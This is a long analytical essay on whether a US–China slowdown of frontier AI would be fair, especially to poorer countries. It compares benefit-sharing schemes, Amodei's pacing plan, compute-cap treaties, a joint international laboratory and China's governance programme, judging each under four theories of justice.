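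Lowering AI subscription prices in poorer countries and supplying them with chips both have practical problems. In January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. If OpenAI charged less there, customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. Chips are of little use without people who can program them, and in 2022 reportedly only one in five AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

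Money is the most flexible option because the recipient can spend it on anything, including things unrelated to AI, but it is hard to get. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise now to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Companies may agree more readily while such profits are hypothetical, but they will have more reason to break the promise once they have the money.

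Dennis and colleagues also consider whether benefit sharing is unnecessary. Software spreads easily, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's free Llama models. Markets may therefore distribute much of the benefit without a sharing program. But a slowdown treaty could interfere with those markets, which gives its drafters a responsibility they would not otherwise have.

### Justice, inducement and legitimacy

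In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They begin with the obstetric forceps, which a family of London surgeons kept secret for more than a century to protect their business, while mothers and babies elsewhere died. One of their five arguments, based on human rights, is that people have a strong claim to a technology if it is the only way, or the best feasible way, to meet their basic needs.

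They accept that this claim weakens as people's needs are met, and that AI may not yet be necessary for most basic rights. Their other arguments apply more broadly. One is that inventors draw on knowledge that people all over the world built up over centuries, which leads to a conclusion close to Leo XIV's universal destination of goods without its theology.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions a shorter argument that everyone should share the benefits of AI because everyone bears some of its risk. An odd consequence is that the safer a slowdown made AI, the less anyone would owe to outside countries. The argument also wrongly puts sharing the benefits before reducing the risk, since a family living beside an explosives factory wants the factory made safe before it wants a share of the profits.

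*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources could persuade states behind the frontier to join a safety treaty. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons. Sharing can backfire if it helps a country that is nearly able to compete, since that country may then decide to race. Giving money is safer than giving technology, though a government could still spend the money on chips.

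The choice between these two reasons affects who gets the benefits. A government that is buying cooperation will pay the countries whose refusal would hurt most. The United Arab Emirates could host a rival data centre, and the Netherlands makes machines that chipmakers need, so both could demand payment. Chad could not, although it has a much stronger claim in justice. If the leading countries owe Chad something, they cannot fairly withhold it until Chad signs their treaty.

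The third reason is legitimacy. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes writing benefit sharing into the constitution of a single international AI laboratory, so that people would see the laboratory as an effort for all of humanity. People accept institutions more readily when they gain from them. But a government can share benefits with people it never consults, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the claim to benefit as separate from any right to help govern the technology. Kayikwamba Wagner demanded a part in setting the rules, which free software would not provide.

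### The Frontier AI Collaborative and later promises

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known early design, the Frontier AI Collaborative. It would be a partnership between governments and companies, modelled partly on Gavi, which helps poor countries obtain vaccines. The Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI, adapt it to neglected languages and needs, and price it fairly. Governments could make membership conditional on stricter AI regulation. The Collaborative could also use its AI to repair weaknesses in power grids and other infrastructure before attackers find them.

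Ho and colleagues were unsure that the body they had proposed to distribute powerful general-purpose AI systems would be an effective way to promote development. Poor countries face obstacles much deeper than a lack of access to AI, and the body might distribute dangerous systems.

Governments and companies have since promised parts of the plan. The United States launched a partnership in 2024 with $100 million for training and access in developing countries, but Dennis and colleagues judged early in 2025 that no existing initiative was large or inclusive enough to count as a global scheme. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies endorsed voluntary commitments that included better coverage of neglected languages, according to 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*. In September South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub. That month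 Xi also promised training courses and help with open-source AI to the BRICS countries, which include India, Brazil and South Africa, a day after the group called for wider access to AI, according to The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* (2026).

India has also built up its own supply of computing power. By July 2026 its government had allocated 9.3 million hours of computing on AI chips, according to Kumari in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*. That equals about 1,060 chips running continuously for a year, which is useful for models in Indian languages but tiny by frontier standards.

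The largest offers of help come from the two rivals, so accepting help may mean taking sides. CircleID notes that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI and chip supply chains, on the sidelines of its own summit. Ho and colleagues had hoped instead for a neutral coalition that could moderate the race.

### Would sharing spread dangerous capability?

Wider access gives more people the chance to misuse AI, for example to design a biological weapon or to spy on a whole population. Developers cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it. Sharing chips and training methods could also create more competitors at the frontier, each with a reason to skimp on testing. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm could outweigh all the benefits, and that poor countries might suffer most because they have fewer resources to respond.

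One reply is that the leading countries could share older systems, but this is only partly convincing because a model's age does not make it harmless. Sharing a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is reasonably safe a year later if the hospital has repaired them by then. Defences against a new disease may take much longer to develop. Old models also bring limited benefits. Free Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months, so a year-old American model might add little to what a clinic in Ghana could already download.

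Another reply is to share restricted systems. A company can keep a powerful model on its own servers, let doctors and teachers use it over the internet, and block dangerous requests. It can also supply narrow tools, such as a program that reads chest X-rays, which few people could turn into a weapon. This answers most of the safety objection. But control over access also lets a company or government cut off a ministry of health, and Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could use that power to force policies on countries that depend on them.

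The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for member states that cannot get it elsewhere because of a political dispute or another disruption, an arrangement Ho and colleagues cite as a model. A treaty could similarly help to protect other countries from losing access to AI, though only partly, by requiring each rival to keep essential AI services running for countries that the other had cut off. It could also let an independent panel decide whether a refusal on safety grounds was genuine. The guarantee would be weakest if both rivals wanted to punish the same country.

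### Do poor countries lose more from delay or gain more from caution?

Estimates of what poor countries would lose from delay differ enormously. The Straits Times cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. If a slowdown delayed that whole gain by a year, the region's economy would be about 0.4 per cent smaller throughout the decade than it would otherwise have been. By the earlier formula for a treaty that halves the risk of catastrophe, people in the region should accept that loss if the risk without the treaty is above about 0.8 per cent.

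The World Bank is far more optimistic and thinks AI could bring developing countries a century of development in ten years. If incomes normally grow by 2 per cent a year, a one-year delay would then cost about 18 per cent of income while the boom lasted, and the risk would have to exceed about 30 per cent to justify the treaty. This calculation treats a temporary loss as permanent and so exaggerates the cost, but it shows why a government that believed the World Bank might resist any delay.

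However, the World Bank's forecast depends on countries quickly closing gaps in electricity, internet connections and skills. Only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?* reports that Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's people but 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, while the United States has nearly 45 per cent of that capacity. People without a connection cannot use today's models, so they lose little if next year's arrive late. New medicines are an important exception, because patients can take a drug that AI helped to discover without going online.

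When AI development is delayed, people in poor countries lose only the benefits that would have reached them. By the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. If AI's benefits spread as slowly as those vaccines did, poor countries have less to lose from a slowdown. They also have more to fear from an AI-assisted epidemic, since they would again wait longest for a vaccine. If AI's benefits were shared more widely, poor countries would lose more from a delay and so have a stronger claim to compensation from the countries that impose it.

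Middle-income countries have more to lose, both from rapid AI development and from slowing their own adoption of it. Foreign companies employ about 2.36 million people in technology and business centres in India, CNA reports, and the first effect of AI there may be fewer jobs for new graduates. A worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development would give those graduates and their employers time to adapt. If India alone slowed its adoption, the work could move to competitors that automated faster.

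Poor countries probably gain more than they lose from slower training of frontier models, unless the risk of catastrophe is very small or AI would spread much faster than earlier technologies. This would change if the treaty also took existing models off the market or made them much more expensive. Outside countries would then lose benefits every day of the slowdown, and they could reasonably demand that the two rivals keep those models available or compensate them.

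## Current proposals judged by the same questions

The terms of a slowdown determine both whether it hurts outside countries and whether it is fair between the two rivals. By December 2026 the main proposals were Amodei's plan for pacing, treaties that cap compute, a single international laboratory, and China's programme of shared governance without a slowdown. This section compares them on the same six questions.

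1. With what baseline does the proposal compare itself?
2. Who carries the cost?
3. Do the same limits bind both rivals?
4. Who has a say?
5. What do outside countries get?
6. How does it end?

### Amodei's pacing plan

Amodei said in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed three steps, which need not come in strict order.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
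- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". They need government help with some of this because of legal obstacles.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible, while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

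In November Amodei added an outline for American law that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to Common Dreams, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. thezvi quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to set a minimum that individual states may exceed. He still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", and he wants the United States to talk to China while "holding the line on export controls".

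Amodei's baseline is a race in which China does not slow down. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes his view that American slowing must be "limited by the lead" over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily. On this view, American companies can give up some of their lead to work on safety. But TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes the same essay, in which he asks democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". Companies cannot do both unless export controls restore the lead they give up, in which case the burden falls on China.

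A rough calculation shows how long the reserve might last. Suppose American companies build a new generation of models every six months, each with the help of the last, and a 90-day wait stretches the interval to nine months. They would then make eight months' progress a year instead of twelve. If Chinese companies did not slow at all, a seven-month American lead would last 21 months. With a 60-day wait, it would last 28.

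This is a worst case, because people and older models could keep working during the wait, and Chinese companies learn from American ones. But both figures are shorter than the three to five years in which Amodei hopes a wider lead would make it possible to negotiate limits, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Tighter controls on China would have to make up the difference.

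Anthropic's voluntary measures do not go as far as those it asks Congress to adopt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps new frontier models out of research on their successors for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay to the company's next model "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about a tenth to a quarter of that lead, though only one company accepted the delay.

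American companies, Congress and approved evaluators would make most of the decisions. China would join at the global coordination stage, with the controls on its chips already in place. Other countries would benefit from lower risk, but the three steps include no promise of models, compute or income for them.

### Objections from Beijing and Washington

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. That is true, but the export controls in the essay were already White House policy.

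The telecoms observer Xiang Ligang made a better argument when he pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet openly seeks to widen the American lead in the meantime. This objection would hold even if Amodei's motives were entirely good. The *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". That goes too far, since Amodei wants to negotiate with China, but he would do so late and from a stronger position.

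Ma Jihua told Qi in September that no company would actually slow down. Anthropic has since proved him wrong, though its delay was only six weeks.

Amodei's language may also make his third step harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci accepts that the case for export controls may be sound, but doubts that China will negotiate after being called a "grave danger". He would stress what both sides stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in the Cold War. His evidence is a study of how hostile descriptions of an adversary affect the public, which he admits did not cover political leaders.

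Many American politicians reject any slowdown. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The evidence on the size of the American lead counts against Johnson's first claim, at least for a slowdown of a few months. Amodei rejects the second, and thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

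Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects to the regulator instead. In remarks that Freedom Bunker reprints, he complains that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He adds that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from newcomers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the outside auditors would come from a circle with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

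Some people who want more regulation share part of this worry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. Karpf argues that if Anthropic's funders paid them as much as its engineers, they would depend on those funders, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have those supervisors.

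If American critics do not trust the evaluators, Beijing can hardly accept the evaluators' word that American companies have slowed down. A law that gave evaluators public funding and legal powers would help, but a treaty would still need some inspectors whom China helped choose.

### Treaties that cap compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of such a treaty, which Miotti wrote while at the AI company Conjecture. It would have required every party to ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the elementary calculations that chips perform, and to regulate systems above 10²¹. The ban covered developing, possessing and using these systems, whether military or civilian. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best model of the time, at about twenty times the upper limit, so OpenAI would have had to switch it off.

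This would have erased much of the American lead at once, which made the draft unusually fair to countries that were behind and hard for the leading country to sign. Miotti's treaty would also have taken effect once two states had ratified it, so two small countries could have started it while the leading ones stayed out. Parties would have promised to work in good faith to spread the benefits of safe AI, but the promise had no amounts or dates, like the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament.

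Two years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Californian nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, produced a fuller draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the following limits.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| New training between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
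| New training below 10²² | Free |
| More than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one place | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Banned |

Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on chips would reach well beyond the largest companies.

The ban on research is the most controversial part, but without some limit on research, the cap would soon stop restraining anyone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level where monitoring starts.

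But the same ban creates an unfairness that is easy to miss because the limits are equal. Unlike the 2023 draft, this agreement lets people keep using existing models. Suppose the best American model took 10²⁶ operations to train. A Chinese company limited to 10²⁴ would need methods a hundred times as efficient to match it. Developing them would take a little over four years at the usual rate of progress, but the agreement would stop the research needed for that progress. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, yet the United States would keep whatever advantage its existing models give. The two countries could remove this advantage by retiring those models, or by giving each other equal use of the safe ones.

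The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could admit others, especially states with great power or influence over AI development. Scher and colleagues argue that this structure reflects geopolitical reality and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Other countries would gain security and access to AI infrastructure by joining. Countries that refused could face export controls and sanctions, and the members might use stronger measures against a state that tried to build superintelligence.

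There is a good reason to bind every country. By their estimate, an American pause might last only six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries alone might last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. But that doesn't justify excluding other countries from the council. A university in Nairobi with 20 H100 chips would have to move them to a monitored facility, under rules Kenya had no part in making.

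The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. These conditions track the danger more closely than a fixed date would, but they leave the Council to decide when the evidence is good enough. Finke's plan, which expires after five years unless the parties renew it, gives a dissatisfied country an earlier chance to reopen the terms.

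The length of the halt people should accept depends on whose lives they count. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies their agreement. Bostrom's model, which counts only people now alive, gave no delay at that level of risk, and most of those people would die of other causes during a halt of several decades. Anyone who also counts future generations, or who expects safety research to be slow at first, will come closer to the view of Scher and colleagues.

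### A single joint laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes that member states ban training above about 10²⁴ operations everywhere except in one international laboratory, the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Companies could still build narrow tools, such as programs that read medical scans. The laboratory would be disconnected from the internet and located in a neutral place, perhaps Singapore. It would first try to build safer models that are as capable as existing ones, and would build more capable models only if it succeeded.

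For rival nations, a shared laboratory has one great advantage over a cap. Members would share what it produced, so neither side could use the pause to get ahead in secret without breaking an obvious rule. Sharing early results such as new medicines would cost almost nothing. But joining would not guarantee a share of control. All members would join the ban, while security concerns would limit the most advanced research to a smaller group. The paper sets aside the question of political feasibility. It also proposes export controls on countries that do not sign, so patients there might wait longer for the medicines because their governments refused.

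Later writers have tried to say who would be in charge. Miotti and three co-authors returned to the idea in *A Narrow Path* (2024), which pairs a twenty-year ban on superintelligence with an international research laboratory. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would split control and profits equally between the United States and China. In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought took Intelsat as their model. Governments set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites together, and it became a private company in 2001.

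Intelsat is a useful example because its members were so unequal. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes, in line with its investment, and a later agreement capped any member at 40 per cent. If votes in an AI laboratory followed shares of the world's compute, the United States would have 74 per cent and could decide everything alone. With a 40 per cent cap, it would need partners. But rather than wait for better terms, the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival organisation in 1971. China might do the same if Americans offered it a minority vote in a laboratory that had a monopoly on the strongest AI.

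In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should control all dangerous atomic work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to stop first and trust the Americans to follow. A joint AI laboratory would raise the same problem unless American companies handed over or shut down their most advanced models on the day China closed its own programmes.

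### China's programme without a slowdown

China rejects the idea that fair governance requires slower development. Qi quotes its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, asking all parties to promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organisation was established in July 2026.

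China's programme builds on the principle in Beijing's 2023 initiative that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. Its baseline is a world without American barriers to chips and models, so China counts the controls as losses and their removal as only what it is owed. The programme includes training for developing countries and wider access to technology. It also addresses safety through shared standards and risk assessment, but sets no limit on the pace of development.

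This proposal's chief merit is that no other starts with outside countries. But sharing benefits does little to reduce the danger. In the invented race, Country C could expect 10.2 points under a slowdown. To do as well in a race at full speed, it would need its benefits from foreign AI to rise from 20 points to nearly 38. A country that thinks the risk is tiny can reasonably prefer more sharing to a slowdown, but one that takes the risk seriously needs both.

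If Beijing wrote the new organisation's rules and then invited others to sign them, *China Daily*'s complaint about the American club applies to China too. An organisation of governments, like China's earlier doctrine of a shared future, also does little for people whose own government ignores them.

### The US–China dialogue by December 2026

Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda when Trump and Xi met in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Amodei applauded the incident channel the two leaders agreed to set up. By early December the channel's status was still unclear, and little else was public beyond Bessent's unconfirmed account of an understanding on military AI.

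The dialogue restricts nobody, so neither side can easily call it unfair. A working channel could also help with the harder negotiation over restrictions. Countries that disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about which terms are fair, and accident reports would give both governments the same evidence. But a country that reports honestly exposes its weaknesses to a rival that might report nothing. The two governments could reduce this problem by defining which incidents must be reported and setting the same short deadline for both.

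### The six answers compared

| | Amodei's plan | Compute cap (2025 draft) | Joint laboratory (MAGIC) | China's programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | A race that an unrestrained China might win | A race towards superintelligence that may end in extinction | The same race | A world without American barriers |
| **Who carries the cost** | American companies lose time, Chinese ones lose chips | Frontier developers, and people waiting for better AI | Every frontier company | Nobody pays for restraint, so everyone keeps the risk |
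| **Same limits for both rivals** | Not until China agrees to some | Yes for new training, but existing models stay | Yes, if neither controls the laboratory | Yes, because nothing limits the pace |
| **Who has a say** | American companies and lawmakers, later China | The United States and China, then states they admit | Member states, with fewer in the advanced research | Governments that join |
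| **Outside countries get** | Lower risk | Lower risk and access to infrastructure, or sanctions if they refuse | Shared benefits if they join, export controls if not | Training and wider access |
| **How it ends** | No date, but American slowing stops when the lead runs out | When safety research meets agreed conditions | The laboratory advances as it proves its systems safe | Nothing to end |

### How the four theories judge them

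The **mutual advantage** view takes each side's bargaining position as given, so a defender would see nothing unjust in export controls that improve the American position. He might still call them unwise, since Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that a wider lead can make the follower less willing to pause. He would favour the compute cap if the risk is high enough, because in the game between two equal rivals, neither gains by breaking a joint slowdown once the risk passes about 7 per cent. He would also accept that the two powers run the Council, because they could do the most damage outside it.

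He would find the joint laboratory harder to recommend to a leading country that expected to win the race, unless that country got more votes or more of the profits than its rival. China's programme would be easy to sign because countries would give up so little. But the race would go on, so they would miss the main benefit of cooperation.

A **Rawlsian** imagines representatives of peoples who do not know which people they represent. The representatives would welcome the evaluators and waiting periods in Amodei's plan because these restrain the leader. They would reject open-ended chip controls because any of them might represent the follower. The controls also do not fit the pressure Rawls allows on outlaw states, since Amodei ties them to the size of the lead and not to China's conduct.

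These representatives could accept the compute cap if other peoples had a real part in the Council and the advantage from existing models ended or came under shared control. They would accept a joint laboratory only if no single government could direct it, because a people that depended on another's monopoly would lose much of its independence. They would approve of the equal standing that China's programme promises every country, but would not think this made up for leaving them all in danger.

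A **cosmopolitan** cares more about the people affected than about their governments. Chinese patients and students did not choose the policies that provoked export controls, so a cosmopolitan would want exemptions for them even if the controls made the world safer. A cosmopolitan would prefer the compute cap, because it protects everyone and leaves today's AI in use, but a halt of several decades would deprive sick and poor people of large benefits. A cosmopolitan would want good evidence of danger before supporting such a halt, and would want poor people to benefit from existing models during it.

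By the same reasoning, it is right to share medicines, as MAGIC proposes, and wrong to withhold them from people whose governments stay out. The training and access in China's programme are also good, provided they reach people and not just ministries.

A **common-good theorist** would first judge each proposal by its aim. Amodei's plan aims to prevent a catastrophe, but also to give democracies the largest possible lead, which China has no reason to want unless safety requires it. The compute cap has the right aim but fails on participation, since most countries would have no seat. MAGIC does better because any country may join and benefit, though its penalties for outsiders are hard to reconcile with the idea that every country is a member of the community. China's programme does well on participation and access, but it treats development as the shared good and leaves the conditions for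 everyone's survival to voluntary precautions.

All four theories could support placing independent evaluators inside American companies and requiring American waiting periods, since neither measure would impose anything on China. If the risk of catastrophe is around 10 per cent or more, each theory gives both rivals a reason to prefer equal, verified limits on the most dangerous AI training to an unrestricted race, though a cosmopolitan would resist a very long halt. All four are compatible with training people in poorer countries and providing safe AI tools there, which governments could add to a cap or a joint laboratory.

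They disagree most about models that companies built before the limits began. A defender of mutual advantage would let the United States keep whatever benefit it could bargain for. A Rawlsian would object if those models gave the United States power over other peoples, but could accept it if they only made Americans richer. A cosmopolitan would care much more about what the models could do for a patient in Chengdu or Nairobi than about which government held them.
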